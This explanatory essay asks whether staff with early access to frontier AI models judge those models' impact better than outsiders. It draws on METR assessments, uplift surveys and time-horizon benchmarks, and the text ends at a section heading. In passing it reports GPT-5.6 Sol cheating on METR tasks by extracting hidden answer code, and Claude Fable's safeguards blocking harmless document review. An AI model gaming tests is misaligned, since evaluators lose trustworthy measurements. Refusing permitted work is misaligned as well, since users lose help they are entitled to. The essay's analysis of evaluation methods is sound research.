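# Are insiders with early access to a frontier AI model better judges of its transformative impact than outsiders?

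## Who counts as an insider, and what are they judging?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Staff at the company that builds one usually work with it for weeks or months before the public can, and many of them expect larger effects from AI than outsiders do. In April 2026, for instance, the AI company Anthropic published a staff survey with an estimated productivity gain of about four times from its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. An outside researcher guessed that the gain was about 1.55 times in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

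One view is that Anthropic's staff were closer to the truth about Mythos because they had used the model and the public had not. Another is that money, secrecy and like-minded colleagues distort what insiders believe and say. Part of the disagreement was about what "productivity" meant, so the terms need defining first.

### From training to release

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, the company shapes the model into an assistant that behaves as intended. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the steps from training to release. Early signs in training suggested that the model was unusually strong. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review before giving staff broad access, to check that the model would not damage internal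 systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February. Outside groups, including government bodies, tested the model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic then released it only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity.

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it releases the model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define the term a little more narrowly, as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies, and some never to be released, because a company may gain more from using its best model to automate its own research than from selling the model to rivals.

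Releasing a model narrows the gap in access between insiders and outsiders but doesn't close it. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from the summer of 2026, lists five causes of the gap. Two of them, non-release and delay, keep a model from outsiders for a time. The other three remain after release: safeguards that make the public version refuse some requests, prices and usage limits, and the company's ability to train the model further for its own tasks. The essay says safeguards will probably matter little. In the comments, a researcher at the research group Forethought disagreed from experience, saying that Anthropic's Claude Fable had fairly often blocked harmless work such as reviewing documents. So an outsider who is disappointed by a released model may not have tried quite what the company's staff use.

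### Who can see what

An insider is someone inside the company that built a model who uses or studies it before the public can. An outsider relies on released models, published documents and public data. The same person can be both, since an OpenAI engineer is an insider about OpenAI's next model and an outsider about Anthropic's. Buck points out in *How useful is the information you get* that, apart from gossip, staff mostly get news of other companies when everyone else does.

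Executives have the widest view within a company. They see budgets, customer demand, release plans and company-wide totals that nobody outside could compile. For example, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour (Fortune, 2026). (An agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task on its own.) Researchers know how the company trained the model and which experiments failed. Engineers watch the model work on real code all day and are well placed to learn where it fails. None of them sees everything, because companies keep some projects secret from most of their own staff. Buck guesses that a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway from a well-connected outside researcher's to the chief executive's.

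Team leaders also see how a model affects a schedule. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, in which he wrote that having the model Astra before its release had moved some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux knows what the old schedule was and what else changed it, which an outsider has no way to know, but he also has a product to sell.

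Two groups are borderline insiders. Early-access customers, such as the partners who received Mythos Preview, can try a model on their own problems before the public can, but they learn little about how the company made it or what it does for the company's research. Outside assessors with access learn more about the company but sometimes less about the model. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's research. Its staff had internal performance data, staffing figures, employee surveys and about 15 interviews, but not unrestricted use of the unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they also could not publish most of the evidence they had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

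Outsiders are an equally mixed group. Independent AI researchers can test released models and draw inferences from published figures. After Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much this increased a researcher's total output. The increase would be less than eightfold because coding is only part of the job, but every standard economic model he tried put it above twofold. The result depends on his assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues reject the conclusion.

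Economists study employment, wages and output across whole industries. Nobody can observe these from inside a lab, but the data show an effect only after businesses have adopted the technology. Forecasters turn all such evidence into dated probabilities that others can later score. Journalists hear what staff will not say in public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Such reporting can establish that the fear exists, but not whether the models warrant it. Ordinary users know nothing about the next model, but they know how a current one handles their own work, often in settings that no lab has thought to test.

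News coverage also leaves out detail. METR's assessment of Anthropic concerned progress on well-defined tasks, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened with the simpler summary that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### Three objects of judgement

Transformative impact is change in research, the economy or society on the scale of a major technological revolution, such as those brought by steam power and electricity. A program that saves accountants an hour a day would not qualify. The term is loose, so an insider who calls a model transformative may be judging what the model can do, how much it speeds up the lab's own research, or what it will do to the economy and society.

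People conflate a model's capability, its effect on AI research and its effect on society because one may lead to the next. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) cites economic models in which AI agents take over AI research and compress many years of progress into months, with possibly enormous effects on society. But either step can fail. A very capable model may hardly speed up a lab whose experiments are all delayed by a shortage of chips, and even if a lab doubles its pace, the hospitals that buy its products may take ten years to change how they work.

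A common measure of a model's abilities is its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, most of the ten-minute ones and few that take a week. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models and found them improving rapidly at abilities that matter for AI research. An insider may already know of an unreleased model with a longer horizon than any public one.

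Uplift is how many times more a person or team achieves with AI than without it. Speed uplift measures the time saved on tasks, and value uplift measures the worth of what gets done. The two can differ widely. In an example from METR (2026), a researcher uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard in one hour instead of eight, so the speed uplift on that task is eight. If the dashboard hardly matters to the project and the researcher would not have built it without AI, the value uplift is close to one, which means almost no gain. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median answer was three times for speed and, depending on the wording of the question, between 1.4 and two times for value.

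That partly explains the dispute over Mythos. The Redwood researcher took a fourfold uplift to mean that Anthropic would gain as much from its AI as it would if every technical employee did everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking, without AI. He doubted that the staff meant this, and suspected that employees who had considered the question in detail would put the figure nearer to 1.5. If most respondents were thinking of the time they saved on the tasks they now do, four and 1.55 could both be honest answers.

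Research acceleration is how many times faster a lab's models improve than they did in an earlier reference period. If a lab's models once needed twelve months to gain ten points on an ability index and now need six, its research acceleration is two. The figure doesn't identify the cause of the speedup, which may be AI's help with research or something else, such as buying more chips. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had improved by more than the earlier trend predicted, and attributed the extra gain to something other than AI's help with research.

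Getting from uplift to research acceleration takes a theory of how research works. The Redwood researcher's version is short enough to give in full. Let L be the factor by which staff speed up and C the factor by which computing power for experiments grows. Progress in AI research then speeds up by

L^0.55 × C^0.45.

With L at 4 and computing power unchanged, that comes to about 2.15. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to such research and the rest to larger training runs, which staff uplift doesn't affect, so overall progress speeds up by a factor of 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75. With his own guess of 1.55 for L, the same calculation gives about 1.2.

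The exponents are guesses too. He finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for L, and over that range a fourfold uplift yields an acceleration of about 1.3 to 2.1. Anthropic's danger threshold for automated research is an acceleration of two, meaning two years of progress in one. The company estimated that reaching it through staff productivity would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, or about fortyfold, but under the Redwood formula a little over fivefold is enough. People could not tell which estimate is right by using the model every day.

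### The argument for trusting insiders

The case for insiders rests on four premises:

1. Insiders have more evidence about a new model than outsiders do.
2. That evidence bears on the model's transformative impact.
3. Insiders read the evidence well.
4. Insiders report what they conclude faithfully.

Insiders are the better judges if they have relevant evidence that outsiders lack and read it correctly. Whether they report faithfully matters only when outsiders have to rely on their word. An engineer could judge a model's impact correctly and still be no help to the public, for instance because a contract forbids the engineer to speak.

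Few people deny outright that insiders have more evidence, but they usually object that the advantage is small. Buck puts it at about two and a half months of news, and each employee has it for only one company. Outsiders have evidence of their own, such as the economist's data on hiring.

One objection to relying on insiders is that they can know a model well without knowing much about the world that will use it. This objection is weakest for claims about the model itself. Claims about a lab's pace already require something like the Redwood formula, and claims about employment require facts about employers, customers and laws that insiders can't learn from using the model.

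Some critics accept that insiders have better access but doubt that they analyze the evidence better. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its own staff, that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on other evidence that included its own tests. The insiders were therefore probably right, but not for the reasons they gave. It is harder to tell who was right in a later case. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version of Anthropic's August report and other non-public data, but METR still read the evidence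 differently from Anthropic. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The same August report is also relevant to whether insiders report their judgments faithfully. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in the private version that its central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public statement matches the central estimate but omits the uncertainty. This omission made the acceleration look smaller, whereas people usually suspect AI companies of exaggerating out of commercial interest. An outsider who discounts every insider's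 claim as hype would have adjusted in the wrong direction here.

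## What do insiders learn before outsiders do?

The estimate that insiders learn things about two and a half months before well-informed outsiders comes from a thought experiment by Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research. He compared taking a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, where he would learn the private information employees normally learn, with having a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise know n months later. He estimated that the two would be equally useful if n were 2.5. The company staff he asked gave a similar median answer, but he was not very sure of the figure and wished someone would run a proper survey.

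The value of inside information depends on who gets it and what they want it for. Buck counted information only so far as it would help him make AI go well, so a trade secret valuable to a rival counted for nothing unless it also bore on safety. He is also an unusually well-informed outsider who talks to company researchers all the time and hears the rumours, and a few researchers have told him things that looked to him like leaks. Someone who follows AI through the newspapers would probably gain much more than 2.5 months from a job at OpenAI.

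His figure of 2.5 months covers the value of a company's internal information but leaves out the advantage of working with the newest models. One reader who commented on Buck's post argued that seeing all of a lab's internal information would teach a person less than being able to run experiments there.

### What the news is about

Buck sorted the news into three areas. He thinks safety work and company attitudes are the most important, then what new models can do, then algorithms and model architecture.

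On safety, employees know how their company trains its current models to behave, what tends to go wrong and how the company fixes it. Buck's main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. He thinks outsiders know very little about how the leading companies do it, although a commenter on his post replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had been fairly open about it. Employees can also watch how their managers react to evidence that a model is misbehaving, which outsiders can hardly observe even though it isn't exactly secret. Some employees told him that what they learned inside had moderately changed their views on the danger of misaligned AI, while others said it had made little difference.

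This ranking suits someone who wants to make AI safer. A model's capabilities matter more than how its makers trained it to behave to someone asking how much it will change research or the economy. So even if insiders have a lead of 2.5 months on safety matters, their lead on transformative impact could be shorter or longer.

Buck put algorithms last because he doubts that the companies have many valuable secrets. His evidence is the performance of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers have less computing power and worse data than the leading companies, so if they also lacked important secrets, their models should be far behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index.

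That evidence is weaker than it looks. *How far behind are open models* reports a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on. Open-weight developers also probably train their models partly on the output of closed ones, as Buck acknowledges, so they can benefit from a secret without learning it. Anthropic, at least, believes that its rivals can still learn from it. In METR's assessment of the company, it explained its redactions as removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

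Buck names three pieces of technical knowledge he would have liked to have earlier. First, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. Second, OpenAI was secretive about using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train models to reason in writing before they answer. He hears that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew. Third, he thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains in ability. At least one public scenario of very fast progress relied partly on such gains, so an insider would have had reason to expect less progress than its readers did.

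Insiders can also tell which ideas a lab takes seriously long before anyone knows whether they work. One reply to Buck said insiders know this years ahead and called it a much better signal than social media posts, though some of the ideas fail. But another warned that employees who are sure their company has the secret to some ability may ignore outside research on it.

### How long companies have held models back

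OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length, secret for about ten months, counting from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, to the release in September 2024. Outsiders waited much less time for information about Claude Mythos Preview. Buck puts the gap between internal deployment and published test results at one month, but it was closer to six weeks. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026 and that Anthropic published the 244-page system card on 7 April.

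These figures measure different intervals, so they don't form one series falling from ten months to one. The GPT-4 figure starts at the end of pretraining, before post-training. The o1 figure starts with a research project that may have been far from the eventual product. The Mythos Preview figure ends with the publication of a document, when most outsiders still could not use the model. The record does support Buck's narrower claim that companies no longer conceal a new model's abilities for very long, which he attributes to competition.

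Several things limit insiders' lead. Employees don't know all of their own company's secrets, let alone its rivals'. Gossip also gets out. Some companies track rumours about their competitors well, and Buck often learns about one company from friends at another. Insiders also don't always recognise what they have, since both ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 surprised people inside the leading companies.

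### What a few months are worth

A lead of 2.5 months sounds small, but its worth depends on how fast models are improving. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a model's horizon doubles every d months, then a lead of m months multiplies it by

2^(m/d).

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model 2.5 months further along the trend would have a horizon about 1.6 times as long. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so that model's would be about 44 hours.

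The long delays of the past fell in a period of slower doubling. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days, or 6.5 months, over its whole record since 2019. For the years since 2023 the estimate was about 131 days, or 4.3 months. The same lead gives quite different factors at the three rates:

| Lead | Doubling every 6.5 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
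| 2.5 months | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 7 months (GPT-4) | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 10 months (o1) | 2.9 | 5.0 | 6.9 |

GPT-4's seven-month release delay began in 2022, so the slowest doubling rate probably fits it best, and at that rate the delay amounted to about one doubling. A company that held a model back for as long at the late-2026 rate would be nearly two doublings ahead of the public.

The factor of 1.6 gives only a sense of scale and doesn't measure any actual model, because Buck's 2.5 months covers news of all kinds and he thinks the lead on capabilities in particular has become small. Time horizons may also exaggerate what a model can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's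 data and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. If practical ability improves at that slower pace, a lead of 2.5 months gives insiders less of an advantage than the table suggests.

### Has the gap widened?

Buck expected insiders' lead to shrink in the short term and grow later. Competition shrinks it, because a company that holds back a finished model gives its rivals time to catch up, and he doubted that OpenAI could hold back a leading model for seven months again. But if one company pulls well ahead because its models are speeding up its own research, it will be under less pressure to release its best model, and the versions it sells may fall further and further behind the one its researchers use. Outsiders might also hear less gossip. He also expected companies to sell more finished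 products, such as research and coding agents, from which outsiders learn less about the underlying model. Disclosure rules, by contrast, reduce the lead. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* makes a similar prediction and raises the concern that policymakers would lose sight of the most capable systems.

Part of the condition for a growing lead now seems to hold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged from the public version of METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, though Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. But Buck's argument also requires one company to be clearly ahead. If OpenAI and Anthropic both speed up, each still has to worry about the other.

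The most direct evidence of a wider gap is Mills's report for Axios on 24 November 2026. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic described unreleased models far more powerful than any the companies had released. Recent breakthroughs had shocked the companies' researchers, although the models did not yet surpass people in virtually every field. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

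Nobody in the report gave the gap in months or test points, so it can't be compared with Buck's estimate. People who want a company to hold a model back have a reason to stress how powerful it is. But many sources at two competing companies gave similar accounts, and the spokespeople Mills quoted talked about safety requirements and did not dispute that the gap exists.

The mathematical results are better evidence, because outsiders can check them instead of taking an insider's word. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. The Riemann proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification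 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

The proofs don't show how large the gap is, though. To measure it, someone would have to give the same problems to the best public models with the same guidance and computing power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that the companies use something like 10,000 times more computing power on their AI than ordinary users do. Part of the apparent advantage of the companies' models may therefore come from extra computing power rather than from a better model. Outsiders learned of these abilities while the models were still unreleased, whereas OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. The gap in access to models has probably widened since Buck wrote, but it is much less clear whether the information lead has widened too.

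Private data did change estimates of the speed of research. Mowshowitz writes that, with only public models, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Adding Anthropic's internal models rules out that interpretation and raises the estimated pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

METR's assessment had a large effect on one group of well-informed outsiders, the forecasters of AI development at the AI Futures Project. Less than three months before METR published it, even their most aggressive forecast gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's findings that AI was already doing so. They all now think AI that can replace the best human researchers will probably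 arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they name METR's report as the biggest single reason.

Mowshowitz doubts that outsiders had to wait until November to learn how fast progress was. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and people with inside information had been saying loudly that progress was fast. He made only minor changes to his own forecast and was surprised that others, including METR's staff, were surprised. If he is right, some of what insiders knew was already public in September. Outsiders who discount what companies publish about themselves still waited until November for someone they trusted to confirm it, so the insiders' lead over them lasted longer.

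Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about how to combine it even after seeing it.

### The case for giving outsiders access

If outsiders judge worse because they lack the best models, one remedy is to give some of them access. *Model access for third-parties* proposes this for safety researchers, auditors, forecasters and similar groups, but not for the general public, rival companies or governments. It predicts that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and suggests that equal access might help outside organisations more than having ten times the staff.

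The essay argues that a fixed delay in access gives insiders a larger advantage as AI progress speeds up. It uses figures from a model by the AI Futures Project, in which insiders have an uplift of 2.8 in software research in June 2028, while people using models three months older have about two. By February 2029 the insiders have 84 and the others nine, and three months later the figures are 1,700 and 84. With the same three-month delay, the insiders' advantage grows from 1.4 times to about 20 times. These figures assume that AI research speeds up explosively, and the writer thinks they overstate the gap because outsiders' work gains less from AI than software does. The dates also predate the forecasters' November revision, which would make them earlier.

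One reader objected that the companies need to release better models to keep their revenue growing. The essay's writer replied that they could sustain themselves for a while with Mythos-class models, private demonstrations to investors, government money or other lines of business, but gave only about a 10% chance that those were the last widely released models. Another commenter supported the proposal, saying that insiders may need it too. A company could restrict its best model to a small, secret group, which would make most of its own staff outsiders in practice.

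Using a model and studying it require different kinds of access. A forecaster who wants help with research needs the full-strength model at an affordable price. An auditor may also need to retrain it, look at its internal workings or switch off its safeguards. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for testing before release, according to one commenter, but Apollo, another testing organisation, had no such version of Claude Fable. This matters especially for judging how much a model speeds up research, because Fable's safeguards restrict work on AI research. A METR researcher wrote that testing only the restricted version would be pretty bad for measuring AI research abilities. The same researcher could not remember exactly what METR was allowed to disclose about its access, but said METR always states in its evaluation reports which version it tested.

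## What can months of use show that test scores cannot?

Even a tester with good access gets much less time with a model than the people who work with it. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had access to it for 10 business days and tried it on five tasks. Employees who use a model every day for weeks or months may learn things that a trial that short can't show. That possibility is the strongest reason to think their judgement is better.

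### What people learn from long use

Over months of use, people learn which tasks to give a model. Anthropic (2025) interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude. They mostly delegated work that was easy to check, self-contained or boring, and kept strategy and design decisions for themselves. Many had learned what to delegate by trial and error, moving on to harder tasks as their trust grew. If a model succeeds at half of its tasks and nobody can predict which half, someone has to check everything. An experienced user who can predict this will give the model only the tasks it can do and get far more out of it, although its test score is the same.

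Long projects also reveal problems that may not show up in a single task. Some of the engineers spent more time on certain work with Claude than they would have without it, because they had to clean up its code and understand code they hadn't written. One described a "cold start problem" in which Claude lacked much of what the engineer knew about how the team's software worked, and doing the job was quicker than explaining it.

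People who use a model repeatedly learn to recognise particular kinds of failure. A security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing a talented junior engineer might suggest. Only someone with experience could see the danger. A test would have caught it only if the test writer had anticipated it.

Staff can also use a model on a scale that few customers can afford. One Anthropic researcher had many copies of Claude explore different approaches to a problem at once, and compared this to having "a million horses" instead of a faster car. If Peter Wildeford's estimate of a 10,000-fold difference in computing power is anywhere near right, someone on a public plan has little idea what the same model does at that scale. But this advantage comes from the lab's budget, so a rich enough customer could buy some of it.

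Over months, a team's habits change too. Anthropic's staff had begun to ask Claude their questions before asking colleagues. One employee sent it 80–90% of their questions, and a senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often. Another engineer said a couple of weeks of building, meeting and revising could shrink to a working session of a couple of hours. But about half of those interviewed said their team worked together much as before.

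### What Anthropic found among its own staff

The interviews were part of a larger study. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. They put their productivity gain at 50% on average, up from 20%, and 14% of them said that Claude had more than doubled their productivity. Anthropic also analysed 200,000 internal transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. Between February and August, staff gave the agent harder work and stepped in less often:

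| Claude Code transcripts | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of actions without human input (average) | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns per transcript (average) | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Task complexity, on a scale of 1 to 5 (average) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Share involving new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Share involving code design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

The last two rows describe only the mix of work. Because of how Anthropic drew its sample, they can't show whether staff built more features in total.

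Respondents estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it. Multiplying that by the average share of work they did with Claude gives about 16% of all their work. This extra work included data dashboards, documentation, additional testing and experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. A test score can't capture this gain, because a test includes only tasks that someone has already chosen. The added value may be small, since staff had presumably left most of these jobs undone because other work was more important, but exploratory experiments may occasionally turn up something valuable.

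Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* has weaknesses, most of which the company acknowledges. About half the respondents had answered a post on the company's internal chat, so enthusiasts were probably over-represented. The first item asked for the respondent's name, which may have discouraged criticism of the company's product. Respondents also had to remember how they had worked a year earlier, and people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

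The staff didn't need a secret model to get these results, because the most capable models available at the time, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, were already on sale. So the study is evidence for the value of long, heavy use, which an outside software company could also have had, but it offers little evidence about early access.

Newer data also suggest that results depend a lot on what the user knows. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically decided what to do and left Claude to work out how. The more a person knew about the subject of the work, the more Claude did per instruction and the more often the session succeeded. A programming background mattered little, since people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers.

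### Why scores are a poor substitute

METR's time horizons are among the best-known measures of AI ability, but METR can estimate them well only if models fail enough of its tasks. By January 2026, the latest models failed relatively few of the 228 tasks, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Only 31 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

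METR has so few hard tasks that its horizon estimates for the best models are very uncertain. It put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticized the shortage of long tasks, and a reply on METR's behalf conceded that the horizon of the next model, Opus 4.6, was too long for METR to measure accurately. The estimates also depend on the choice of statistical curve. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

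The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend still needs careful interpretation, because Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outsiders can therefore follow the pace of progress fairly well from scores, but they learn less about what the newest model can do, which its daily users see for themselves.

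Some models also cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. People who work with a model for months have more chances to notice cheating, but they can miss it if they only glance at the results.

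In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tried to fix some of these problems with longer and more open-ended tasks, but they reported that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Models were weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. Models are getting better at designing evaluations, though. METR rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

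METR could score the designs only by asking people who build evaluations professionally whether they would use them. A lab researcher who asks a model for ideas every week makes the same kind of judgement, less systematically but many more times. Where no automatic scoring exists, this experience may be the best evidence available.

Experience can show that a model is worse than its scores suggest. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Naam says such gaps arise because benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark, so they leave out much of the mess of real work. Someone who knew only the scores would have overrated the models. OpenAI's staff had reason to know better, and outsiders learned of the gap once OpenAI published the data. Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing data of the same detail and quality.

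Researchers can also test a person and a model together. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. An experiment like this can check part of what insiders say about a new model, and random assignment rules out the possibility that keener people chose the better model. But everyone had the same assigned task, so the pilot couldn't measure what people gain by choosing the right work for the model or by taking on projects they would otherwise have skipped.

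### Practical and conversational expertise

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to state the rule they follow, and nobody learns to ride from a description. If judging a model is a similar skill, an outsider can't learn it from a system card. Insiders would also struggle to explain it, so they could be right about a model but unable to convince anyone.

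In *Rethinking Expertise*, the sociologists Collins and Evans start from the same idea of tacit knowledge but allow for more expertise among outsiders. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is fluency in the field's language without the ability to do the work. People acquire this fluency by spending a lot of time with practitioners. Reading a field's publications isn't enough, because someone who only reads them may not know which ones practitioners consider important, according to a reader's notes on the book, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009).

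Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes a description of the pair's best-known experiment. A judge asked colour-blind people and people with normal colour vision open-ended questions, without knowing who was who, and could not tell them apart. The researchers attributed this to the colour-blind participants having heard people talk about colour all their lives. Collins considers this kind of fluency essential to large scientific collaborations because, as he told Physics World, no expert can have every technical skill a collaboration needs.

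An outside researcher as well connected as Buck has something close to interactional expertise in how the labs work, and practical expertise with released models. But outside experts lack practice with the newest model, and conversation only partly makes up for that. A colour-blind person who can talk convincingly about ripe tomatoes may still be unable to pick one out by its colour. An outside expert can ask an insider good questions and spot a bad argument, but can't contribute new observations of a model that only insiders have used. When a model is a few weeks old, outsiders have also had little time to learn about it from conversation, especially if the people who know it aren't free to discuss it.

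A reviewer in American Scientist objected that Collins and Evans's scheme makes sense when a single specialty is clearly the relevant one, but not when several compete. Predicting AI's transformative impact requires several specialties. An OpenAI engineer may have practical expertise in building software with a new model but know only what a newspaper reader would about how hospitals buy it.

### Matt Shumer's essay

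In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who heads a company that makes an AI writing assistant, made the argument from use in an essay that drew more than 80 million views, according to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*. In the version Fortune published, *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic changed everyone's life. He described telling a model in plain English what he wanted built, leaving for hours and coming back to find it done better than he could have done it himself. He wrote that one recent model had something that "felt, for the first time, like judgment. Like taste." He thought most people underrated AI because they were judging it by the tools of 2023 and 2024.

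Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objected that Shumer's evidence was almost entirely personal. He also rejected the comparison with the pandemic because a technology, unlike a virus, has to get through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and liability rules to spread. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Shumer got right*, accepted that AI can do long, complex tasks at record speed but called Shumer's tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

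Pavón's point about institutions is the stronger of his two. Shumer's extensive personal experience is reasonable evidence that a model can build an app, but poor evidence about how fast other industries will change. His remark about taste is harder to assess. Nine months later, METR's staff still did not find the evaluations that models designed useful, although taste in apps and taste in research may be different abilities.

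Shumer's company doesn't train frontier models, and the gap he described was mainly between people who use current tools heavily and people whose impressions come from older ones. He told CNBC that his "core message" was that workers should start using and experimenting with AI. Anyone who took this advice could close much of that gap without working at OpenAI.

### Do outsiders catch up?

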